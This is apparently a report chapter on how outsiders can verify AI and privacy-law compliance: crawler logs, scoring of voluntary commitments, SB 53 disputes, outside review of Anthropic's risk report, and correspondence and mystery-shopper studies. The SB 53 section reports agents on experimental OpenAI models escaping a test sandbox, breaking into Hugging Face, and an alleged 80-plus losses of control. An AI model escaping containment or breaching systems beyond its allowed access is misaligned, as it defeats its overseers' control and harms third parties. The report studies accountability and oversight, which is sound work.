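Both laws rely on developers' own accounts of their data, and outsiders can check few of the claims. Statements about crawlers are an exception, because websites record visits in their server logs. Many sites list the pages that crawlers should not fetch in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, but providers filling in the EU template are meant to describe how they respect such opt-outs, so a visit to a forbidden page could contradict a published statement.

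Researchers can check whether crawlers obey robots.txt by using the logs of existing websites or by building a test site. On an existing website, a crawler that never fetches a forbidden page may be obeying the file, or it might not have fetched the page anyway. On a test site, researchers can forbid a page, wait, and then allow it again. A crawler that obeys robots.txt should stop fetching the page and then resume.

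The most widely reported figures come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots and helps publishers charge them for access. It has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt doesn't work.

| Period | What TollBit measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Share of AI bots' requests that went against robots.txt | 13% |
| October to December 2025 | Share of AI bots' scrapes that went against robots.txt | 30% |
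| January to June 2026 | Share of identified AI page fetchers that reached forbidden pages on European sites | About 15% |

The spring 2025 figure comes from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), the late 2025 figure from Digiday, and the 2026 figure from PPC Land (2026). The 2025 figures are shares of requests, while the 2026 figure is a share of bots and covers only Europe, so the drop from 30% to 15% doesn't mean that bots became more compliant.

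Even the rise during 2025 is hard to interpret, because a bot's violation rate can increase without any change in its behavior. If a bot never reads robots.txt and fetches pages at random, 13% of its requests will break the rules when websites forbid 13% of their pages, and 30% will when they forbid 30%. Websites were adding restrictions against AI bots in this period, which probably explains some of the increase.

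The 2026 figure also has little bearing on training. Page fetchers load a page when a user asks a chatbot something, whereas training crawlers collect pages in bulk. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person has requested the page. Anthropic says in its documentation that all three of its bots follow the file. TollBit counts a visit to a forbidden page by either company's fetcher as a bypass, although the visit would contradict only Anthropic's stated policy.

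PPC Land also cautions against reading too much into a low count, because a bot that few sites forbid has few chances to break the rule. Only 9% of European websites forbid Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

Logs can undercount a company's crawler visits, because a crawler can pose as a human visitor, or overcount them, because someone else's program can use the crawler's name. Researchers can catch many programs using a false name by checking whether the visit came from an internet address that the company has published as its own. They should also ignore visits just after a change to robots.txt, since OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust.

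A confirmed visit to a forbidden page can disprove a provider's claim that its crawler always obeys robots.txt. It doesn't prove that the provider trained on the page, because developers discard much of what they collect. A server log with no visits from the crawler doesn't rule out training either, since the provider could have obtained the page through Common Crawl or another company's dataset. Publishers can only search their logs for a crawler if they know its name, so a summary that omits the name makes the provider's claims about opt-outs much harder to test.

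## Do frontier developers do what their safety documents say?

Outsiders usually can't tell whether frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do what their safety documents say. These companies publish safety frameworks explaining how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Anyone can check that a framework exists, and a completeness review can show whether it covers the required points. It is harder to check whether the company follows the framework, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

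Suppose a developer promises to test the hacking skills of every new model before release and to add safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. A reader can find the promise on the company's website and a test result in the report published with the model, but can't see whether the tests finished before managers decided to launch or whether the safeguards were working on launch day.

### Scoring the White House commitments

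Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on every indicator.

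The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, then read the documents it linked to. A company earned a point if these documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied widely between commitments.

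| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model. The paper gives two average scores for securing them because it gives Palantir two different scores. The 17% average in the abstract matches a score of zero for Palantir, and the 23% in the results matches full marks. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

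Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each awarded about 53% of the points, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company before the whole team settled the final scores. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic therefore means little, but disagreements like these can't explain its 21-point lead over Apple.

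### When silence scores zero

A company scored zero on an indicator if it had done nothing or if it had acted but published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting, which accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, required companies to publish anything. On most of the other 23, a company could have fully kept its commitment and still scored zero.

The rule is hardest to defend for security, because a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that each security point was earned by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. Anthropic, for example, earned a point because its published policy indicated that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and knowing that such a programme exists would be of little use to a thief. Still, the 17% mainly measures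 how much companies say about their security. A company with excellent protection that it never described publicly would score lower than a poorly protected company that published a reassuring description.

Some of the points were also easy to earn. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material. The eight companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks for watermarking, so up to 32 of the 256 points awarded may reflect promises that didn't apply. Leaving those points out would lower the overall share from 53% to 50%.

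The alternative to the zero rule is to take companies at their word, but their claims can be hard to verify. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for paying outsiders to report security flaws, but Wang's team found no statement that the scheme covered its AI systems. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Such replies can reveal unpublished work, but readers can't check them.

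The zero rule is reasonable for measuring what companies have shown the public, but the 53% doesn't show that they broke almost half of their promises. The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, since they may have planned some of the work anyway.

### What SB 53 made binding

The White House commitments carried no penalties, but California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The transparency report for each new model must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

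The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

Under SB 53, developers largely write their own rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models with the same safeguards, and only the one that had promised more would be breaking the law. A high compliance rate would not necessarily mean that models were safe.

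This arrangement is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision also affects outside checks, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

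No one seems to have published a systematic scoring of the SB 53 frameworks across companies yet. The most specific outside reviews are the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI. These are allegations, and no court or regulator has announced a finding that OpenAI broke SB 53.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first allegation in February 2026, days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In the model's safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its internal risk classification, the Preparedness Framework. The company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

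The Midas Project said that a High rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

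One question in dispute is what the framework required, which anyone can investigate by reading it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI also published its clarification with the model instead of amending the framework beforehand, which counts against the company because a rule hardly binds a developer that can reinterpret it at launch.

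If OpenAI's reading of the framework is correct, the allegation depends on whether the model could work independently for long periods, which can't be determined from documents. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but the benchmarks may not measure long-range autonomy in the framework's sense.

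### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's later allegation relies more on documents anyone can check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The framework committed the company to assessing each new model and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

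OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken California’s AI safety law at least three times that year.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements.

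That answer works better for cybersecurity than for loss of control. OpenAI published a cybersecurity rating of "critical", the highest level, for Astra, so readers could learn about its hacking risk, though on a different scale. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so there was no equivalent rating.

Anyone can confirm from the reports that the tiers are missing, but it is less clear that leaving them out is a breach. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, and its lawyers could argue that the framework required no more than that. However, SB 53 requires a public summary of the assessments made under the framework, and a report that leaves out loss of control entirely seems unlikely to satisfy that duty. The Midas Project has a strong case on this category, though a court would have to decide.

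### What the Attorney General has done

In February the California Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Its later public actions followed a different event in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The office announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. It was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

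California sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law can also cover business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 may still play a role. But that possibility doesn't make the lawsuit a confirmation of the Midas Project's allegations.

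The state does make a similar accusation about conduct in its lawsuit. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

If the figure of 80 is right, it shows how much outsiders can miss. The public first learned of the July attack because Hugging Face noticed it and published an account. OpenAI may not have had to report it under SB 53. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law requires reports only of incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

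A subpoena doesn't guarantee full answers either. The state complains that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Comparing companies by the incidents they disclose would also be unfair. When KQED reported on the attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. The other developers may have had no such incidents, or some that they did not disclose.

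### Promises that companies withdraw

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year that compares leading developers. In its 2025 editions, outside experts graded the companies using public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Companies can use the questionnaire to report practices they have never published, so a gap in their public documents need not count as failure, but these answers are self-reported. Some companies do not reply, so the experts have less evidence about them, and a poor grade can partly reflect a decision not to answer.

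The latest edition before the Hugging Face attack covered nine companies. According to KQED, the edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Researchers can check this kind of claim by comparing saved versions of a framework.

Researchers who measure whether companies keep their promises need to record changes to those promises as well as breaches. If a company promises to pause at a threshold and then carries on, it has broken its promise, but the same conduct is consistent with its framework if it deletes the promise first. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Researchers who record only breaches could therefore find that compliance had improved in a year when the promises got weaker.

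### Reading a risk report with and without inside access

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a direct comparison between what the public could read and what reviewers with inside access could learn. The 186-page public version contains admissions that reflect badly on the company. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes one of them, an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content) that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Any reader of the public version has to make a similar assumption.

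In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

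METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated from its figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that number, but Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone scoring the public report for completeness would have given it full credit on this question because its answer was clear.

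In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could have suspected this but couldn't have established it without the private estimates. The review doesn't prove that Anthropic broke a promise, because METR found only that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold, not that they had.

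Using this access took a lot of work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

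METR estimated that capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Inside access showed that Anthropic was less sure in private than its public wording suggested, but did not produce a precise answer.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports with less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

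| Who reviewed the August report | What they could use | What Anthropic could do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Public readers | The public version | Nothing |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | The internal version | Veto the review or redact it; it did neither |
| METR, November | The internal version, other private data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information |

In November, Anthropic used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent the public from checking METR's reasoning on the points that matter most. METR was free to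 publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, so readers know which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see.

Outside review can also lead a company to correct its documents. After METR reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, it prepared an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR published both versions in May, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

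## What happens when researchers write to companies or pose as customers?

Many companies don't reply. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues asked California's registered data brokers, which sell personal information about people who aren't their customers, what information they held about one of the researchers. They never heard back from 43% of the brokers they contacted. Like most of the evidence on these methods, this finding is about compliance with privacy law rather than AI rules. The study is a precedent for testing AI obligations, but few published studies have tested one this way.

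### Designing a correspondence study

A correspondence study needs a list of recipients that have a duty to answer and a sender who has a right to ask.

The sender can be real or invented. A company may already hold data on a real person, which gives the researchers something to check, but a web search may reveal that the person studies privacy. An invented person hides the purpose of the study, but some companies ask for identity documents, which researchers can't ethically forge. A company could also argue that it owed no reply to someone who doesn't exist.

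Requests should use the same wording for every company and name the legal right, so that nobody mistakes them for general enquiries. It is fairest to use the channel the company prescribes, such as a web form. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, normally allows companies one month to respond. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) allows 45 days for access and deletion requests, and a company can take another 45 if it tells the consumer.

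Reminders can change the result considerably. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes research in which 56% of cases needed a reminder before the organisation sent a non-automated answer, and 13% needed more than four. Companies have to meet the deadline whether or not anyone reminds them, so researchers should record the result at the deadline and again after each reminder.

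Coders sort the outcomes into no reply, refusal, partial reply and adequate reply. They need to decide in advance how to treat automatic messages, which can make up a large share of the responses.

### What California's data brokers did

One of van Kempen's co-authors, a California resident, made all the requests under their own name. The state's register listed 543 brokers. The team excluded 89, including 50 duplicate registrations, and contacted the other 454. About 52% answered within 45 days, 5% answered late, and 195 (43%) never answered.

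The 43% probably understates the problem, because the researchers excluded 29 brokers for faults of the brokers' own, such as a dead website or an email address that bounced. Counting these as failures gives 224 of 483, or 46%. On the other hand, 69 of the 195 brokers counted as silent had acknowledged the request but never followed up. Counting those acknowledgements as replies would lower the rate of silence to 28%.

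Brokers with a web form answered 71.5% of requests, while those contacted by email answered 42.4%. The form itself may not be the reason, since a broker that has built one has probably also assigned someone to handle requests.

In *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues used two invented people to test the rights to have data deleted and to opt out of its sale.

| Request | Sender | Brokers contacted | No reply, as the researchers counted it |
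|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A real researcher | 454 | 43% |
| Deletion | An invented man | 322 | 70% |
| Opt-out | An invented woman | 358 | 14% |

Brokers replied explicitly to about the same share of deletion requests (97, or 30%) and opt-outs (at least 100, or 28%). The researchers' coding largely explains why brokers seem to have ignored most deletion requests but honoured most opt-outs. For opt-outs, the researchers accepted the page that appears after someone submits a form, because the law requires only that consumers have some way to confirm the result. They didn't accept it for deletions, because the broker has to tell the consumer whether it has complied.

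The 70% could therefore be too high. About three quarters of the deletion requests went through forms, so if every confirmation page counted as a reply, at most 25% of requests would have gone unanswered. A page should count only if it answers the request, as "Your data was deleted" does and "thank you for your request" doesn't.

Since August 2026, brokers have also had to process requests that Californians make through a single state portal. In mid-November it was still too early to tell how well this worked, because brokers have up to 45 days to collect the requests and another 45 to act on them.

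### Why a public register helps

These figures are much closer to compliance rates than any that researchers have found for New York's hiring law. Data brokers must register with California every year, so outsiders know which companies must comply. A broker must also reply even if it holds no data, so it can't excuse silence by saying it had nothing to send. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, contrast this with null compliance in New York, where the public can't tell which employers the law covers.

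Researchers also used California's broker register to check whether brokers post the number of privacy requests they receive, as the law requires. About six weeks after the July 2025 deadline, 9% of the 522 registered brokers had posted every required figure, and 45% had posted none. Since the duty applied to all of them, the missing figures are evidence of widespread violations. One likely reason is that California fines brokers $200 a day for not registering but has no fine for failing to post these figures.

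Posted figures may also be wrong. Brokers report this information to the state too, and Gueorguieva and colleagues could match 457 brokers across the two sources. Only 27 had identical figures in both, and 77 gave the state lower figures than they posted.

A register doesn't include brokers that illegally fail to register, and these may be even less likely to answer a request. The 2025 edition also contained misleading data because the agency had replaced missing answers with zeros. Readers couldn't tell whether a zero meant that a broker had received no requests or had left the question blank.

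### A reply is not an adequate reply

Studies of requests in Europe found response rates from 55% to 93%, according to a comparison by van Kempen and colleagues. The 55% rate dates from 2016, before the GDPR applied, and the lowest rate since then is 57%. The two studies that found 93% chose companies that already held data on the requester, so their results don't show that European companies are more compliant than Californian brokers.

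A response rate can be a poor measure of compliance. In the study that reported the 57% rate, no website gave the researchers their data. The researchers had identified themselves only by their IP address, which is weak proof of identity, so some of the refusals may have been lawful.

In California, only 22 of the 259 brokers that answered sent any data. Five of those 22 sent little more than the details in the request, and three listed only the categories of data they collected. Most of the others said they had nothing on the researcher, a claim the team couldn't verify. One broker clearly held data, because its identity quiz included the researcher's exact address as a possible answer, but it never replied to the request.

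Researchers can spot some false replies more easily when they invent the sender. In the deletion study, about eight brokers said they had deleted the invented man's data. They may have meant the details in his request, but if not, they reported deletions they hadn't made.

Researchers with real accounts can look for gaps in a company's replies by repeating a request years later. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, compared what seven large online services sent in 2018 and 2023. Amazon's later reply included 44 new files with old data, some of which should have been in the first reply. None of the services met all the requirements in 2023. One of Amazon's replies contained 15,906 files in 212 folders with no main page for navigating them, but a researcher who recorded only whether data arrived would have counted it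 as a success.

### Posing as a customer

Mystery shoppers follow a script and record what they see and when it appears. The script has to control what the tester reveals, because a duty may depend on what the company knows about the user. Testers should also repeat each visit, since a notice that is missing once may have failed to load.

Consumer Reports and researchers at Wesleyan University posed as shoppers to test privacy opt-outs. They switched on Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that asks websites not to sell or share a visitor's data. Then they put items in the shopping carts of 40 online retailers and visited 10 publishers' websites to see which advertisements appeared. Twelve retailers (30%) seemed to target them with advertisements based on those shopping visits. Some of the other 28 may not use this kind of advertising at all, so the lack of targeted advertisements doesn't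 show that they respected the signal. Repeating the test with the signal switched off would help identify those retailers.

In paired testing, two testers follow the same script and differ in one trait, such as age, so a consistent difference in treatment probably comes from that trait. For example, testers could open two accounts on each of 50 companion chatbots, one for a 15-year-old and one for an adult, and check whether each account receives a reminder to take a break.

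| | Adult gets a reminder | Adult gets none |
|---|---|---|
| **15-year-old gets a reminder** | 12 chatbots | 14 chatbots |
| **15-year-old gets none** | 2 chatbots | 22 chatbots |

The observed rate for the younger user is 26 of 50, or 52%. To test whether age matters, the researchers look at the 16 chatbots that treated the two accounts differently, which split 14 to 2. If age made no difference, each would be equally likely to favour either account, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4 times in 1,000.

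The invented man and woman in the data-broker study weren't a pair in this sense, because they differed in age, address, what they requested and how their emails were worded. The study can't show whether brokers treat men and women differently, and it wasn't meant to.

### Asking how an automated decision was made

The AI cases closest to these precedents are requests under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dexe and colleagues asked seven Swedish home insurers, which held 90% to 95% of the market, for this information. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, three didn't explain even the basic workings of the insurance, and another three replied late without a legitimate reason. But the insurers may not have set their premiums through the kind of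 automated decisions the article covers, so it's still unclear whether it applied to them.

A ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU has made it clearer what an adequate reply would contain. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the ruling, summarised in the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied, not just hand over an algorithm, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may also be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

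Researchers could turn the ruling into a coding scheme like this one.

| Reply | Possible code |
|---|---|
| Nothing after one month | No reply |
| "Our scoring method is a trade secret" | Refusal |
| A general list of factors, such as income and age | Partial |
| The personal data used in this decision and how they affected the result | Adequate |
| "We did not make an automated decision" | Scope unclear |

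A refusal based on trade secrets isn't necessarily a violation, but the company has to give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Coders should therefore record whether the company offered to do this.

No large study seems to have applied the court's criteria to companies' replies. A sound one would recruit several people recently turned down by each lender, since an invented person has no decision to ask about. The volunteers would send identical requests, and two coders would score the replies independently. If a lender gave the same explanation to people with very different finances, it would probably be a standard text. The researchers still couldn't be sure that a more specific explanation was true. They could look for contradictions between replies, but they shouldn't test an explanation by submitting loan applications with false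 incomes, which could be fraud.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a similar right, which covers an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to Tech Policy Press. Researchers could test it with much the same design.

European companies may find it easier to refuse such tests in future. In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* that a company may refuse even someone's first access request if it can show that the person had an abusive intention, such as asking only to create a claim for compensation. Researchers who want no compensation are in a stronger position, but volunteers should have a real interest in their own data, as the researcher who wrote to the California brokers did.

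A proposed EU reform would let companies refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", according to Mondaq. Companies would still have to show that a request was unfounded or excessive. Member states agreed their position on the wider package in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The change could affect workers as well as researchers. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a trade-union institute's study that concluded the proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

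### Job applicants, public bodies and companion chatbots

New York City's hiring law lets candidates ask an employer in writing what data its automated tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, if the employer hasn't already published this information. The employer has 30 days to answer. Nobody seems to have tested this right systematically.

The students who searched for bias audits didn't apply for jobs, and fake applications would waste recruiters' time. A better study would recruit people who were already applying. They could forward any notices they received and send the written request after the employer had made its decision. Researchers couldn't verify an employer's reply that it used no covered tool, but a regulator could later check that reply against the employer's records, so a written denial is more useful than a careers page with no audit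 on it.

Researchers can send freedom-of-information requests to public bodies even if no decision has affected them. They could run a correspondence study by sending the same request to every agency on a list. In New York City, for example, 39 of the 58 agencies that took part in the 2025 inventory reported no AI tools. Researchers could ask all 58 for contracts covering software that scores, ranks or predicts, and compare the replies with the inventory. Asking for contracts is better than asking for "algorithms", because an agency may not think of its software as algorithms. Researchers could check the method against the 19 agencies that did report tools. If those agencies' replies left out tools they had already listed, an empty reply from one of the other 39 would be weak evidence that it had no such tools.

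Companion chatbots are well suited to mystery shopping, but no published study seems to have used test accounts to check the reminders required by California's SB 243 or New York's law on AI companions. Automated tests of whether chatbots say they are AI are more common, but short conversations can't show whether a reminder appears after three hours.

A tester checking California's reminder for minors should give an age under 18 when opening the account, and keep proof of this. If the service never asks for an age, the tester could mention one in conversation, but the operator might argue that this didn't mean it knew the user was a minor. New York's law is easier to test because it also covers adults. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they aren't talking to a human. In both states, the tester has to keep the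 conversation going, because the operator could say that a long break started a new session.

Adults should play the minors in these tests, so that no child has to spend hours with a chatbot that may behave badly. Testing a self-harm protocol needs more care, because a tester who imitates a crisis could distress any staff who read the conversations, or take their attention away from someone in danger. Researchers could first ask the operator how it handles such messages, though the test would then be less of a surprise.

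### The study that alarmed its recipients

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University tried to find out how websites handled requests under the GDPR and CCPA. Their software chose websites from a list of popular sites and from datasets of tracking services, and tried to identify the right email address for each. Jonathan Mayer, who led the project, explains on its website that what the software sent depended on how likely the address was to be right. It sent nothing if it found no suitable address, an email describing the study if the address was probably right, and one or several emails imitating real users if the address was more certain.

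The imitation emails didn't mention Princeton or research, and they asked for an answer within 45 days. Some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The team stopped sending emails on 15 December, and Mayer apologised. The researchers told recipients to disregard the messages and had deleted all the replies by the end of the month, so the study could not use the answers that recipients had spent time on.

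The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned that the study may also have made it harder for people to exercise their rights, presumably because companies that receive fake enquiries become more suspicious of genuine ones.

Princeton's ethics board had decided that the project was not human-subjects research, because it was about websites' practices and didn't ask for personal information. The boards that reviewed the two data-broker studies reached similar conclusions. This reasoning leaves out the people who have to answer the emails. The owner of a small website may have no lawyer to ask whether a 45-day deadline is real. The CCPA also doesn't cover many small websites, because it applies only to businesses that have high revenue, handle the data of many Californians or earn most of their money from selling data.

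The later study with invented identities also deceived companies, but it is easier to defend. Its recipients had registered as data brokers and had a legal duty to process such requests. The researchers sent each broker at most one request of each type, and they left out brokers that asked for sensitive information such as a Social Security number. They also checked that the invented names didn't belong to real people. Employees still had to spend time on the fake requests.

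Using real names avoids that deception but can put the requester at risk. In the access study, six brokers asked for the researcher's full Social Security number, and four of them never replied after receiving it. Another broker disclosed most of the driving licence number of the researcher's housemate, who had not agreed to take part. An ethics review should therefore consider the requester and anyone else whose data might appear in a reply, as well as the recipients.

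Deception is most defensible when an honest request would defeat the purpose of the test, as when state auditors posed as complainants to test New York's 311 line. Even then, researchers can reduce the harm by sending a few messages first and asking people who handle such requests whether the wording sounds like a legal threat. They could also announce that they will run tests in the coming year, without giving dates or naming the companies. The announcement might lead some companies to improve their procedures, which could raise the observed compliance rate.

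## Do AI systems identify themselves and mark what they generate?

Most chatbots identify themselves as AI when asked, unless their instructions give them a human persona. The largest developers now say they mark what their systems generate, but outsiders have confirmed little of this since the EU's marking duty began in August 2026. The main obligations are in Article 50 of the AI Act and concern products that anyone can use, so researchers can often test the system itself instead of writing to the company.

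### Who owes which duty

Article 50 gives some duties to the provider that markets a system and others to the deployer that uses it professionally. The table follows Orrick's comparison of the Act with the Commission's guidelines and leaves out the duties on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
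| Mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form | Provider | Standard editing, such as spellchecking, and changes that don't substantially alter the input |
| Disclose deep fakes in a way people can see or hear | Deployer | Personal, non-professional use; evidently artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive disclosure |
| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

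The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

Suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a politician at a meeting that never took place, and posts it on Instagram. Under the AI Act, the company behind the generator must put a machine-readable mark in the file, and the agency must label the picture visibly. The Act gives Instagram neither duty. If a private individual makes and posts the same picture for fun, only the company's duty remains. Researchers who find an unlabelled deep fake online therefore need to know who posted it, and in what capacity, before they can call the missing label a breach.

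The law and the voluntary code of practice also set different standards for marking. The Commission's guidelines let a provider rely on one technique if it works well enough. Signatories of the code have to use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio and video that people will share online. A signatory that gave such an image signed metadata but no watermark would breach the code, but not necessarily the law.

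### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

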